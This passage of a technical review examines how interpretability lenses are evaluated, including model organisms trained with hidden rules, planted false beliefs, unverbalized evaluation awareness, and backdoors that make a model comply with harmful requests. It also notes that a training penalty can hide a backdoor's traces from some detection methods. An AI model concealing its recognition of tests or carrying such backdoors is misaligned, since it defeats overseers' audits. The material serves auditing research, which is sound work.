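Some of this disagreement is about what an early layer would have to contain to count as non-empty. Gurnee and colleagues use the J-lens to study a workspace, meaning content that the model can report and that many later computations use. A word can be readable, and can even affect the answer, without being in the workspace. Blank and colleagues measured how strongly the next feed-forward layer amplifies each lens's directions, and found similar amplification for the J-lens and R-lens on Qwen3.6-27B. Viswanath,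 a commenter on their post, asked about attention instead. If attention copied R-lens directions to other positions more strongly than J-lens directions, the R-lens directions would be better candidates for a workspace.

### Probes as a bound on early reading

Blank and colleagues trained linear probes to estimate how early any lens could succeed. Each probe had to tell apart ten concepts from one category, such as ten famous athletes. For a simple question about one of these concepts, the researchers looked for the earliest layer at which the probe reached 99% to 100% accuracy. The R-lens found the concept earlier than the J-lens and came closer to the probe's layer. For landmarks, the R-lens succeeded at an earlier layer than the probe. The researchers describe the probe's layer as a crude bound and don't put much weight on it.

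A probe for ten athletes can reach perfect accuracy from the name alone. At the name itself, the input vectors for "Jordan" and "Messi" differ enough for a linear classifier to separate them before the model has retrieved anything about either man. At a later position, the probe works only after attention has carried the name there, but it still doesn't need the sport. Perfect accuracy therefore shows that the activation identifies the athlete, while the lens has to show "basketball" for Jordan.

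The R-lens beat the probe's bound for landmarks, so the probe doesn't set a true bound. The probe must separate all ten landmarks almost perfectly, so two that are easily confused can delay its success by several layers. A lens only needs to rank the right word highly for the landmark in the question, which it could do while the probe was still mixing up two others.

A better probe would learn the property instead of the name. One could train it on one group of athletes to tell basketball players from footballers, then test it on new athletes. Success would mean that the activation represents the sport in a form that different players share, which is much closer to what a lens needs. Even then, the result would be a reference point and not a strict limit, because poor training data can make a probe fail.

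### A task where the R-lens didn't help

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, compared the lenses on a different problem, predicting whether a model's answer is wrong. They used each lens to convert words of doubt, such as "unclear" and "contradictory", and words of certainty, such as "conclusive", into directions in the residual stream, then subtracted the certainty directions from the doubt directions. At each layer, they measured how far the activation at the end of the model's reasoning pointed towards doubt, and checked how well this separated wrong answers from right ones of similar length.

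The released R-lens and its matching J-lens were compared at every layer of Qwen3.5-27B. Their curves were strongly correlated, and the R-lens did not improve on the J-lens in the early layers. The comparison used one model and one random seed.

This limits how far the R-lens's advantage extends, but it doesn't contradict the earlier results. The activation came from a marker token that ends the reasoning and has no association with doubt. The model has to gather evidence from thousands of earlier tokens to represent doubt there, and it may not have done so in the early layers. If it hadn't, there was little for either lens to find. The method also averages the directions of many words before taking the difference, so errors in single words partly cancel and a cleaner lens helps less. Still, we would expect this outcome if the R-lens's early gains came mainly from the current token.

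### Reading belief from missing words

A blank readout matters most when researchers draw a conclusion from it, as Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger do in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. They trained Qwen3-8B on nearly 500,000 synthetic documents, covering about a thousand facts, so that it would accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. The trained model often acts on a false fact, and they wanted to know whether it internally represents the fact as false when it does so.

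Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the J-lens's top ten tokens were on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese falsity words, and averaged the count over layers 16 to 28 of 36. Right after the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 falsity words for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. The trained model averaged 0.013 and 0.010. They conclude that the trained model doesn't seem to flag the fact as false internally.

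The study supports this better than most arguments from absence do. These are middle layers, where the J-lens generally works, and in the original model it detects falsity for these facts at this position. Fine-tuning could have changed the representation so that the original lens missed it, so the study also tried a new lens fitted to each trained model. The difference between false and true facts stayed at 0.004 or less. The lens can still detect falsity in the trained models, which averaged 0.31 to 0.34 falsity words when other false statements appeared in the prompt without the tag, compared with at most 0.01 when the same statements were inside it.

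The models' behavior only partly agrees with the falsity readout. When a user insisted twice that the fact was wrong, the original model kept to it in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. But within the trained model, the readout didn't predict which facts would survive the challenge (a correlation of +0.03). After a further round of reinforcement learning, it did (−0.37). So the readout separates the original model from the trained ones, but a low count for a particular fact may be a poor guide to how firmly the model will keep to it.

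A deeper problem is that the J-lens shows what a model is disposed to say, and training on documents that present false facts as true teaches the model not to call them false. This could lower the falsity readout even if the model still represented the facts as wrong in some other way, and fitting a new lens wouldn't reveal that representation. A model that is playing along might also represent "pretend", "suppose" or "fictional" instead of "false", and the English word list contains none of these. Adding them would be a simple check. Another would be a probe trained on true and false statements, which doesn't depend on what the model is inclined to say.

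### What a blank readout is worth

How much a blank should change anyone's mind depends on how often the lens succeeds when the content is there. Let $s$ be the share of readouts that show the word when the activation contains the concept, and $f$ the share that show it when the activation doesn't. A blank multiplies the odds that the concept is present by

$$\frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

Suppose the concept has a 50% chance of being present and $f$ is 2%. If the lens finds the concept in 90% of the cases where it is present ($s = 0.9$), a blank lowers that chance to about 9%. If $s$ is only 0.3, a blank lowers it to about 42%. In the early layers of a J-lens, $s$ may be close to zero for many concepts, and then a blank is almost no evidence that the concept is absent.

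The value of $s$ has to come from cases that resemble the blank one, with the same model, similar layers and the same kind of token position. This value also varies between concepts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* tests this in small systems whose hidden states are known. There, a state's rank in the J-lens depends on how strongly the activation represents it and how consistent its effects are across later positions and contexts. If a concept pushes the output in opposite directions in different contexts, its effects can largely cancel out in the average, so the lens may rank it low even though the model relies on it. A lens that reliably finds countries may therefore miss falsity or doubt.

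Planting content in a model is one way to measure $s$ directly. Viswanath split the vectors for various concepts into the part that J-lens directions can express and the rest, and injected each part separately into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When only the rest was injected, the model answered that it noticed nothing, but the log-probability of the concept's word rose by 21 nats. Viswanath reported this in informal forum comments, and artificial injections may not behave like a model's own representations. But if the result holds up, content almost entirely outside the J-lens's directions can strongly affect a model's output, and a blank J-lens readout can't rule out such content at any layer.

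## Concepts that need more than one token

Some misses are predictable without an experiment. The J-lens gives one score to each token in the vocabulary, so it can't rank a concept that takes several tokens to write. Xijie Gong, Zimeng Huang and Tonghan Wang give an example in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. Their prompt asks for the boundary around an object with gravity strong enough to trap light. To answer "event horizon", the model presumably has to identify a black hole first. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but that token could equally be part of "black coffee". Averaging the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve the problem, because the average is the same for "hole black".

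A predictable failure makes a good test because researchers can write the cases without first searching for prompts on which an older lens fails. But the J-lens is certain to score zero on whole phrases, so beating it on these cases shows only that a new lens can output phrases. Comparing the new lens with others that can also output phrases is more informative.

### Two lenses that can show phrases

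One solution is to prepare the phrases in advance. Template Lens, from the same paper as the J-lens, has a fixed list of words and phrases with a direction for each. To get the direction for "ice cream", researchers write many sentence openings that lead naturally to those words and average the activations at the last token. They then subtract the average over the whole list and correct for variation that all the entries share. The readout ranks the entries by how closely their directions match the activation, so it can't show a phrase outside the list. A public version for Qwen3.6-27B, described in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, has 13,174 entries, or 13,731 with extra phrases.

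Gong, Huang and Wang's Concept Lens makes a new list of candidate concepts for every activation. Its first stage takes tokens from the top 100 of a J-lens readout and treats each as the possible first token of a phrase. The model then receives the source prompt, a statement that it will think of a concept, and the chosen token, and it completes the phrase, for example by adding "hole" to "black". Concept Lens keeps at most 25 candidates at each layer.

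The second stage scores the candidates. To find a direction for "black hole", it runs the model on a short text that says to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The sentence about Paris never changes, so differences in its activations must come from the concept. With $h_t(C)$ for the activation at position $t$ of that sentence when the concept is $C$, the direction and the score are

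$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big), \qquad \text{score}(C) = \cos\big(\text{norm}(J_\ell v_C),\ \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average activation at position $t$ over 300 single-token words, and the weights $\alpha_t$ are larger at positions where the procedure agrees best with the J-lens on those words. If the two activations come from different layers, a regression step converts $v_C$ first. Ordinary tokens get the same kind of score from their rows of the unembedding, so phrases and tokens can be ranked together in one list.

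### Proposing against ranking

To compare the two lenses, the researchers chose the concept pairs, relations and answers, and had GPT-5.5 write a description of each concept. This gave 1,200 pairs, or 2,400 prompts. Most prompts follow a fixed pattern that begins with "Fact:". No concept appears in its own prompt, and each takes two to four tokens in all five test models, which range from 8 to 70 billion parameters. About 37% of the concepts are single written words, such as "blackmail", that the tokenizers split.

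A lens succeeds on a prompt if the concept is in its top ten at any layer within a band that the researchers fixed beforehand for each model. On average, Concept Lens succeeded on 36.6% of prompts when built on the J-lens and 54.5% when built on the R-lens, the variant with the modified backward pass. Template Lens succeeded on 21.7%.

A phrase can fail to appear because it was never a candidate or because it ranked too low. The researchers separate the two by reporting coverage, the share of prompts for which the right concept was among the candidates. They also ran a version of the test in which they added the right concept to the candidates themselves. These are averages over the five models, in percent:

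| Lens | Coverage | Top 10 | Top 10, as a share of coverage | Top 10 with the right concept added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5 | 36.6 | 84 | 89 |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7 | 54.5 | 88 | 90 |
| Template Lens | 25.7 | 21.7 | 84 | 74 |

When the right phrase was among the candidates, Template Lens put it in the top ten about as often as the J-lens version of Concept Lens did. Its overall score is low mostly because its list lacks many of the right phrases. The R-lens's lead over the J-lens also comes mainly from proposing the right phrase more often.

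With the right concept added, scores for individual models ranged from 80.2% to 98.8% for Concept Lens with the J-lens, and from 67.5% to 80.8% for Template Lens. These scores don't establish which lens ranks better, because besides the vocabulary, the right phrase competed with at most 25 other phrases per layer under Concept Lens and tens of thousands under Template Lens. On the other hand, the figures imply that Template Lens succeeded on only about 70% of the concepts missing from its list, so the listed ones were probably easier. Giving both lenses the same candidates would settle which ranks better.

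The researchers also calculated that a random ordering of all the tokens and candidates would succeed on at most 0.08% of prompts in the ordinary test and 0.33% with the right concept added. This rules out luck as the explanation, but not the advantage that related phrases have over random ones.

### Splitting words to get a known answer

The J-lens has no direction for "black hole", so there is nothing to check $v_C$ against. Gong, Huang and Wang therefore tested 500 words that are single tokens in all five models. They made the models read each word in two pieces, such as "air" and "port", derived a direction from the pieces, and compared it with the J-lens's direction for the whole word. The derived direction was closer to the correct word's direction than to any of the other 499 in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases. Averaging the directions of the two pieces identified the correct word in at most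 66.8% of cases.

This test has a proper reference answer, but it starts from text that the researchers supplied. It shows that the second stage can produce a sensible direction for a word split into several tokens, but it doesn't test whether that stage can find a phrase in an activation. The reference answer is also the J-lens's own direction, which may differ from the one the model uses.

Another test comes closer to the problem of telling black holes from black coffee, because it uses 37 pairs of concepts that share their first token. The researchers counted a pair as correct only if each prompt's activation favored its own concept. Concept Lens got between 19 and 26 pairs right, depending on the model, while guessing would get about nine. On Llama-3.1-8B it got 22 right, only four more than averaging the directions of each phrase's tokens, which got 18.

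### Whose phrases, and whose prompts

Coverage depends heavily on who chooses the concepts. People, places and organizations make up about 38% of the benchmark, while the researchers took Template Lens's list from WordNet, a dictionary-like database. A benchmark of everyday compound nouns might have given much higher coverage. The researchers gave Template Lens some help by using 38,400 entries, three times as many as the original configuration, which would have covered only 10.8% of the prompts. But they counted only exact matches, so a synonym on the list didn't count.

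An investigator can also extend a fixed list. Building this one took 20 to 30 hours on an A100 and $1,500 to $2,000 in fees for Qwen3.6-27B, while Concept Lens needs about six minutes of calibration. After setup, Template Lens reads 52 layers in about half a second, and Concept Lens takes about four seconds. Someone who already knows which phrases matter might reasonably prefer the list.

The team that proposed Concept Lens also designed the benchmark, but they built and filtered it without looking at activations or lens rankings, which removes the most obvious way to favor their method. The wording of the prompts is a less obvious problem. For 1,518 prompts that fit the pattern exactly, the team asked for the same answers in three other ways. The J-lens version's success rate ranged from 43% to 56% on Gemma-3-12B, but only from 0.3% to 4.2% on Qwen3-14B, compared with 31.5% for Qwen3-14B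 on the full benchmark. The researchers suggest that Qwen3-14B may not consistently form the concept when asked in these ways. It may also form the concept at an earlier token than the one the lens reads. A miss rate measured with one style of prompt may therefore not apply to another.

### Reading the activation or guessing from the prompt

Concept Lens has access to the source prompt when it proposes candidates. If the prompt describes gravity that traps light, the model that completes the phrases can guess "black hole" from the text alone, as a human reader could. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models produced the exact concept in 89.9% of cases.

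Here too, giving the lens an activation from the wrong prompt can separate reading from guessing. Gong, Huang and Wang ran this control with the candidates and their directions fixed. They took pairs of prompts for which the first stage had proposed both concepts, pooled the candidates, and gave the second stage the activation from the other prompt in the pair. The results show that the ranking depends on the activation. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of concepts in the top ten fell from 71.1% to 0.7%. The smallest drop was on Qwen3-14B, from 64.9% to 10.1%.

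The direction for "black hole" may be detecting related topics rather than the concept itself. The two prompts contain different descriptions, and an activation at the end of a prompt about gravity and light probably represents those topics whether or not the model has worked out that the object is a black hole. If the direction overlaps with them, it will score well on that prompt and badly on its partner. A stricter control would keep most of the words and change the concept, for example by describing an object whose gravity is too weak to trap light.

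As a baseline without the activation, the researchers removed the lens's clue from the first stage, so the model proposed phrases from the prompt alone. The right concept was among the candidates for 54% of prompts on average, compared with 43.5% with J-lens clues. J-lens clues improved coverage on only one of the five models. R-lens clues improved it on four, but reduced it from 61.7% to 43.0% on Qwen3.6-27B.

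They also ranked the prompt-only candidates by how likely the model was to write them after the prompt, which again doesn't use the activation under inspection. When the right concept was among these candidates, this put it in the top ten 71% to 88% of the time, compared with 85% to 98% for Concept Lens's own scoring. On the three largest models the two were within four points of each other. Multiplying the coverage of the prompt-only candidates by these success rates gives a rough estimate for a method that only guesses, shown in the last column (all figures are percentages of prompts in the top ten):

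| Model | Concept Lens with J-lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | Prompt-only candidates, ranked by activation | Guessing only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 61.9 | 41.3 | 30 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4 | 52.6 | 40.6 | 32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5 | 55.7 | 46.2 | 42 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1 | 40.3 | 52.8 | 52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5 | 61.8 | 55.3 | 62 |

The estimate is crude. For Concept Lens's own scoring, the same multiplication comes within three points of the measured result in the fourth column on four models, but is eight points too high on Llama-3.3-70B. Even so, guessing would beat the J-lens version on the three largest models, and the R-lens version clearly beats guessing only on the three smallest. A score of 54.5% on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of reading, even though the swapped activations show some reading. There is no reverse condition, in which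 the model completes phrases from the lens's tokens without seeing the prompt.

The researchers' demonstrations have a similar gap. In one, "humour or irony" ranks 3rd when the context makes a phrase sarcastic and 4,930th when the context is sincere, but a person could have drawn the same distinction by reading the two contexts.

Concept swaps give some independent evidence that the models use these concepts. Adding the direction for the partner's concept brought the partner's answer into the top ten in 20% to 58% of trials, depending on the model and lens, compared with 2% to 5% for random directions of equal size. But the researchers supplied both concepts by name, so these trials don't test whether the lens would have found them.

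### Descriptions in free text

Some methods have a language model describe an activation in its own words instead of producing a list. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests whether the activation adds information by giving the describing model the original text instead. On some tasks, the activation doesn't seem to add any.

Source text can also inflate scores when the describing model isn't given it directly. A natural language autoencoder has one model describe an activation and another rebuild the activation from the description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a version that received activations from 12 consecutive positions. Its descriptions quoted 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A model that rebuilt the activation from the last 12 tokens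 of text, with no description, explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the autoencoder. Most of that 0.8 could therefore come from quotation. The paper doesn't treat this as a major issue at present, because the 12-position version did about as well as the ordinary one on most of the other evaluations.

Guessing can also hide what an activation contains. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that inserts an activation into a new prompt and has the model answer a question about it. The researchers took activations for "broccoli" from a sentence that called the broccoli purple, then asked whether the color was green or purple, and the model answered "green". Across four models, answers matched the stated color 18.84% less often, on average, for objects with a strongly expected color than for objects without one. Part of this drop may be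 accurate reading, since the broccoli activation probably leans towards green even when the sentence says purple.

Their remedy is to ask the same question with the word "broccoli" in place of the activation, and subtract a multiple of the resulting scores from the original ones. This improved performance by up to 33% in relative terms. The same subtraction could expose guesses in Concept Lens, but it also penalizes correct answers that the text makes likely, such as "green" for a piece of broccoli that really is green.

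## Models trained to hold a known secret

Researchers can choose a secret, such as a rule, a false belief or a hidden behavior, and train it into a model. Once the model reliably acts on the secret, they test whether a lens helps anyone find it. They know the correct answer because they chose it, and a model can't guess a fact picked at random the way it can guess that broccoli is green. Researchers call the trained models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

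We know from the training how the model behaves, but not what any particular activation contains. A model trained to prefer Italian food may represent nothing Italian while it does arithmetic, and a lens that shows nothing Italian there would be correct. Most tests with model organisms therefore measure whether a lens helps an investigator, rather than whether each readout is correct.

### Ten answers and a hidden rule

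*Pando*, the benchmark of hidden decision rules mentioned at the start, uses 720 small models. Each is a copy of Gemma-2-2B trained to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields such as its year, brand and price. A randomly drawn decision tree determines the right answer. A tree of depth 1 uses one field, for example "yes if the car is from 2010 or earlier", and a tree of depth 4 combines up to four. *Pando* includes only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of new inputs.

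The models also differ in how they explain their answers. One third learned to give their real rule, one third to give a false rule based on other fields, and the rest to give no reason. The benchmark can therefore show when asking a model is enough to find its rule.

The investigator consists of two language models. The first sees ten of the trained model's answers, along with the output of one interpretability method on the same ten inputs, and writes down its best guess at the rule. The second applies that guess to 90 new inputs. The baseline investigator sees the ten answers and nothing else. These are the percentages of new answers that each investigator predicted correctly, with 90% intervals of roughly two points either way:

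| What the investigator gets besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

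Asking the model for an explanation worked best when it had learned to give a true one, but was slightly worse than having nothing when it had learned to give a false one.

The logit lens changed the result by at most half a point. Gradients and relevance patching did help, and both measure how much each field affects the model's preference for yes over no. Gradients use ordinary derivatives and beat the baseline by 2.6 to 2.9 points. Relevance patching uses relevance-propagation rules, as the R-lens does, and beat it by 3.7 to 6.4 points. Relevance patching's lead was largest for rules of depth 2 and 3. At depth 1 the ten answers are nearly enough on their own, and at depth 4 every investigator was right only about 57% to 61% of the time.

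Even these gains may not all come from looking inside the model. The benchmark includes a simple program that finds decision trees consistent with the ten answers and combines their predictions by vote. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three columns, beating gradients in two and coming within 0.2 points of relevance patching in the last. The program has an advantage because it considers only decision trees, and the rule is one. Still, an investigator could apparently have achieved much of the gain by reasoning better about the same ten answers.

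### Why the logit lens didn't help

The researchers also checked what each method's scores depend on. For five of the car fields, they took the average score that the logit lens gave to the field's name, such as "color". The choice of field explained 47% of the variation in these scores, and whether the model's rule used the field explained another 2%. The logit lens gave "color" much the same score whether or not the model used color to decide. For relevance patching, the choice of field explained 3% of the variation, and whether the rule used the field explained 56%.

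Some of this could be a constant bias toward certain tokens, which one could remove by subtracting each field's average. But by the same figures, the rule would then explain only about 4% of the remaining variation.

It is debatable whether this is a miss. The prompt names all ten fields, so a lens that shows them may be describing the activation correctly, but the investigator needs to know which fields matter to the decision. The benchmark doesn't include the J-lens, which might do no better, since its averaging is meant to remove the effect of how any one prompt uses a word.

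The investigators' results also vary from run to run. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) ran the relevance-patching investigator five times on the same depth-3 model. It proposed a different rule each time, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. A gain of three to five points is meaningful as an average over 240 models, but a difference that size between two lenses on a handful of models could easily be noise.

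### A label for evaluation awareness

Each of these models follows its rule in every conversation. An auditor might also want to detect things that are present only some of the time, such as a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Recognizing a test can change how the model behaves, and evaluators usually look for this recognition by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. But a model may notice a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but brought them up less often on its own (2.3% against 11.0%).

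Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* as a reason to build a model with a label for each conversation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are under evaluation. They then trained it to stop discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning while still adding the sign to its answer. In the main experiments, a system prompt tells the model it belongs to the fictional family.

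The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8% of answers to ordinary user requests from the WildChat dataset. Telling the model in the system prompt that it was not being evaluated lowered the rate to below 1% on every dataset tested, including MMLU. The sign therefore depends on more than the question's format.

It is still a less reliable answer key than a decision tree. Across prompts, the sign was correlated with the original model's remarks about test-like questions (0.42), but not with its suspicions about the user's intentions (−0.09). The sign was also often missing even when the system prompt stated that the model was under evaluation. Between 12% and 38% of answers lacked it on the four datasets used to test lenses, and more than 90% lacked it on two sets of agentic tasks. If a lens showed "evaluation" on such a prompt, it would probably be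 right, but it would be scored as a false alarm because the sign was missing.

### The word list is part of the test

Donnelly and colleagues fitted the J-lens on the original model so that it couldn't pick up what the sign means. They applied it just before the model starts to reason and tested whether the readout predicts that the sign will appear in the answer. This requires a rule for turning a ranked list into a number. They used 22 scoring rules, all based on the probability the lens gives to words about evaluation, averaged over layers 24 to 58. The rules differ in their word lists and in whether they subtract a score for words about deployment or unrelated control words.

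Each result is an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen answer with the sign scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

| Dataset | J-lens, Anthropic word list | J-lens, extended word lists | Best linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user requests) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
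| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with test cues) | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (tasks with hints of a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |
| Median without BBH | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.527 | 0.562 |

The first two columns come from the same lens and the same activations, but the J-lens looks nearly useless for this purpose with the first word list and is the best method in the table with the second. The extended version takes the difference between evaluation words and deployment words, which probably cancels some of the lens's general bias toward certain words. A claim that a lens can or can't detect something should therefore state the scoring rule, and someone comparing two lenses should put the same effort into finding a good rule for each.

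The 0.717 is also optimistic, because the extended version is the best of the 22 rules on these same four datasets. Choosing the rule on some datasets and reporting its score on others would give a fairer estimate.

Results on BBH should carry little weight. Its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, higher than any method in the table. A method could therefore score well on BBH by detecting how the instructions are worded. The other datasets may contain similar cues, so a classifier that uses only the prompt would be a useful addition to the comparison. On Triggers, no method in the table is clearly better than guessing, and the interval for the extended J-lens is 0.454 to 0.578.

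The model hasn't started reasoning at this position, so it may recognize the test only later, even though the sign's appearance is fairly stable across repeated answers to the same prompt.

### An oracle chosen on its own test

An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained further to answer questions about activations inserted into it. Donnelly and colleagues asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, and measured the oracle's preference between the two answers, which gave a median AUC of 0.632. When they switched off the additional training and asked the same question, the median fell to 0.362, so the training appears to be very valuable.

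However, the researchers had chosen the exact question, answer order and layer that gave the oracle its highest median on these same four datasets. When they chose the best of the same 18 options for the untrained version, it reached 0.580. This reduced the gap from 0.270 to 0.052, and they concluded that the oracle adds little.

The untrained version's median AUC of 0.362 is well below 0.5, which means that its score carries information but favors the wrong answer. Reversing its answers would give a median of about 0.638, slightly above the oracle's. Nobody would know to reverse them without the labels, but the comparison suggests that the oracle's training mainly changed which answer the signal favors.

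### The lens against a word counter

In the forum commenter's test with planted hints, mentioned earlier, the J-lens scored 0.746 on held-out examples and the word counter scored 0.690 (presumably both AUCs). The lens's lead was smaller than the margin the commenter had registered in advance, so it did not count as beating the word counter.

As a control, the lens was also run on the same questions without the hint, keeping the labels from the hinted versions. A lens that detects only hint-following should score 0.5 here, since there is no hint to follow. This lens scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter calls this chance, but the interval excludes 0.5, so some of the lens's success may come from the questions themselves. A model probably follows hints more readily on certain kinds of question, and the lens could be detecting the kind of question.

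The commenter also reports that the signal remained when the model's written reasoning was removed from the transcript. The lens then scored 0.620, which is well below 0.746 and not far above the 0.59 it scored in the control, where a random stretch of text of the same length was removed instead. The commenter's full write-up is worth checking before relying on these figures.

### Are planted secrets too easy to read?

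The main objection to model organisms is that training on a narrow topic leaves unusually obvious traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) is the best evidence for this. The study covers 33 organisms built from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations across the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. They decoded these averages into words with the logit lens and with a method that inserts them into another prompt.

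The decoded words often revealed the secret. One model had been trained only on number sequences, in a way that made it fond of cats, and its decoded words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An automated investigator with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

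The researchers suspect a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards cake on every input. When they removed this constant shift, the models got worse on their own training data and better on unrelated text, as expected if they had overfitted. Finding "cake" in such a model is therefore easier than auditing an ordinary model, whose training covered many topics.

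Mixing general text into the training data removed most of the bias in their experiments, though it sometimes made the secret harder to instill. Later results suggest this remedy is less dependable. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, mixed in equal amounts of unrelated data and compared eight pairs of organisms using activation oracles. Mixing made the secret much harder to find in two pairs, much easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

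They also tested more generally how much the result depends on the training method. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military context, and used seven training methods for each. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, oracle, steering, logit-lens and J-lens scores varied widely between methods, and the method that made a quirk easiest to find often differed from one topic to another.

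The quirks were particularly hard to find when they were worked into the data from the model's original post-training, or when a fresh model was trained on the answers of an existing organism. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in ordinary organisms, but only 16.3% of the time in models trained on an organism's answers. A lens's good scores on organisms built one way may therefore be due to how those organisms were built.

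The best results generally came from comparing the activations of the model trained to hold the secret with those of the model it was built from. An auditor of an ordinary frontier model often has no such model for comparison, so a lens's scores on activation differences are weak evidence of how well it would read the frontier model's activations alone.

### When training makes a secret harder to read

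The usual reply to the objection is that organisms are still useful for exposing bad methods. If a lens can't find a simple secret in a model with obvious traces, it is unlikely to find a subtle one elsewhere. *Pando* defends its negative results this way.

This reply holds only if the organism really is an easy case, but narrow training can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to read. Wang and colleagues tested 80 of the car-purchase models and found that their scores on a chat benchmark had fallen to 86% of the original model's. They then built a second version of each model with the same rule, training it to prefer the correct answer to the wrong one rather than to imitate correct answers. This did less damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. After allowing for the depth of the tree, changes in four measures of the models'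 health accounted for 25% of the variation in how much the lens improved, and 1% of the variation in how much the investigator that sees only the ten answers improved.

The result is a correlation, and none of the four measures was individually significant after correction for multiple tests. But the logit lens may have done badly on this benchmark partly because of the state of the models.

Among the original models, investigators more often recovered the rules of those with better general abilities, probably because some rules are simpler than they look. Half of the depth-2 trees depended on a single field. A simple rule is easier to guess, and probably also does less damage while the model learns it. The pattern resembles the effect described above, but it also held for the investigator without a lens, which saw only ten answers, and a model's chat ability can't make a list of correct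 yes-and-no answers more informative.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models to show biases about patients' race, gender or age in medical questions, and measured how many J-lens tokens were relevant to the bias. For race, models that kept more of their medical knowledge had more relevant tokens (correlation 0.49). In one example, the less damaged model's readout included words such as "minimal" next to the patient's race, which hints at the trained preference for low doses, while the more damaged model's readout showed only the race. For gender, models with better chat ability had fewer relevant tokens (correlation −0.40). Damage from training doesn't shift lens scores consistently in one direction, so there is no simple way to correct for it.

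### A twin without the secret

A model organism has a secret that its original model lacks, but it has also been trained on a lot of text related to that secret. A lens may detect only the exposure to related text. To separate the two, Petrowitsch and colleagues train a control for each of their backdoored models. They train the control on the same prompts, including the secret trigger, but with normal answers.

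Two of their apparent successes failed this check, though both would have counted as detections if the only comparison had been with the original model. In one, a method that searches the weights for triggers ranked the trigger near the top, but ranked it just as high in the control, which had no backdoor. In the other, refusal words ranked highly for a model with a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests.

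They also trained versions of each backdoor with a penalty for departing from the original model on ordinary prompts. The penalty pushed the telltale words far down the lists produced by methods that compare activations or outputs on ordinary text, so a narrow secret doesn't have to leave a trace there. Methods that compare the weights were largely unaffected.

These models also let researchers compare lenses directly, because they know which words name each backdoor. They used the logit lens, the J-lens and the newer J++-lens to decode the difference in weights between the backdoored and the original model. The J++-lens groups similar activations and computes an average Jacobian for each group with relevance-propagation rules. It then gives more weight to the groups that best reveal intermediate steps on practice questions. The J++-lens ranked a word naming the backdoor higher than the logit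 lens did in all 12 settings and higher than the J-lens did in 11. It placed such a word in its top ten in 11 settings. All 12 settings use versions of a single 4-billion-parameter model. The lenses were also decoding weight differences, so the ranking may not hold for readouts of ordinary activations.

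## Using one readout to check another

An ordinary frontier model has no planted secret to check a lens against, so a researcher may have only another readout to compare it with. The appendices to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* include two such comparisons on Claude Opus 4.6. Both check the J-lens against natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in free text.

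### How the reference works

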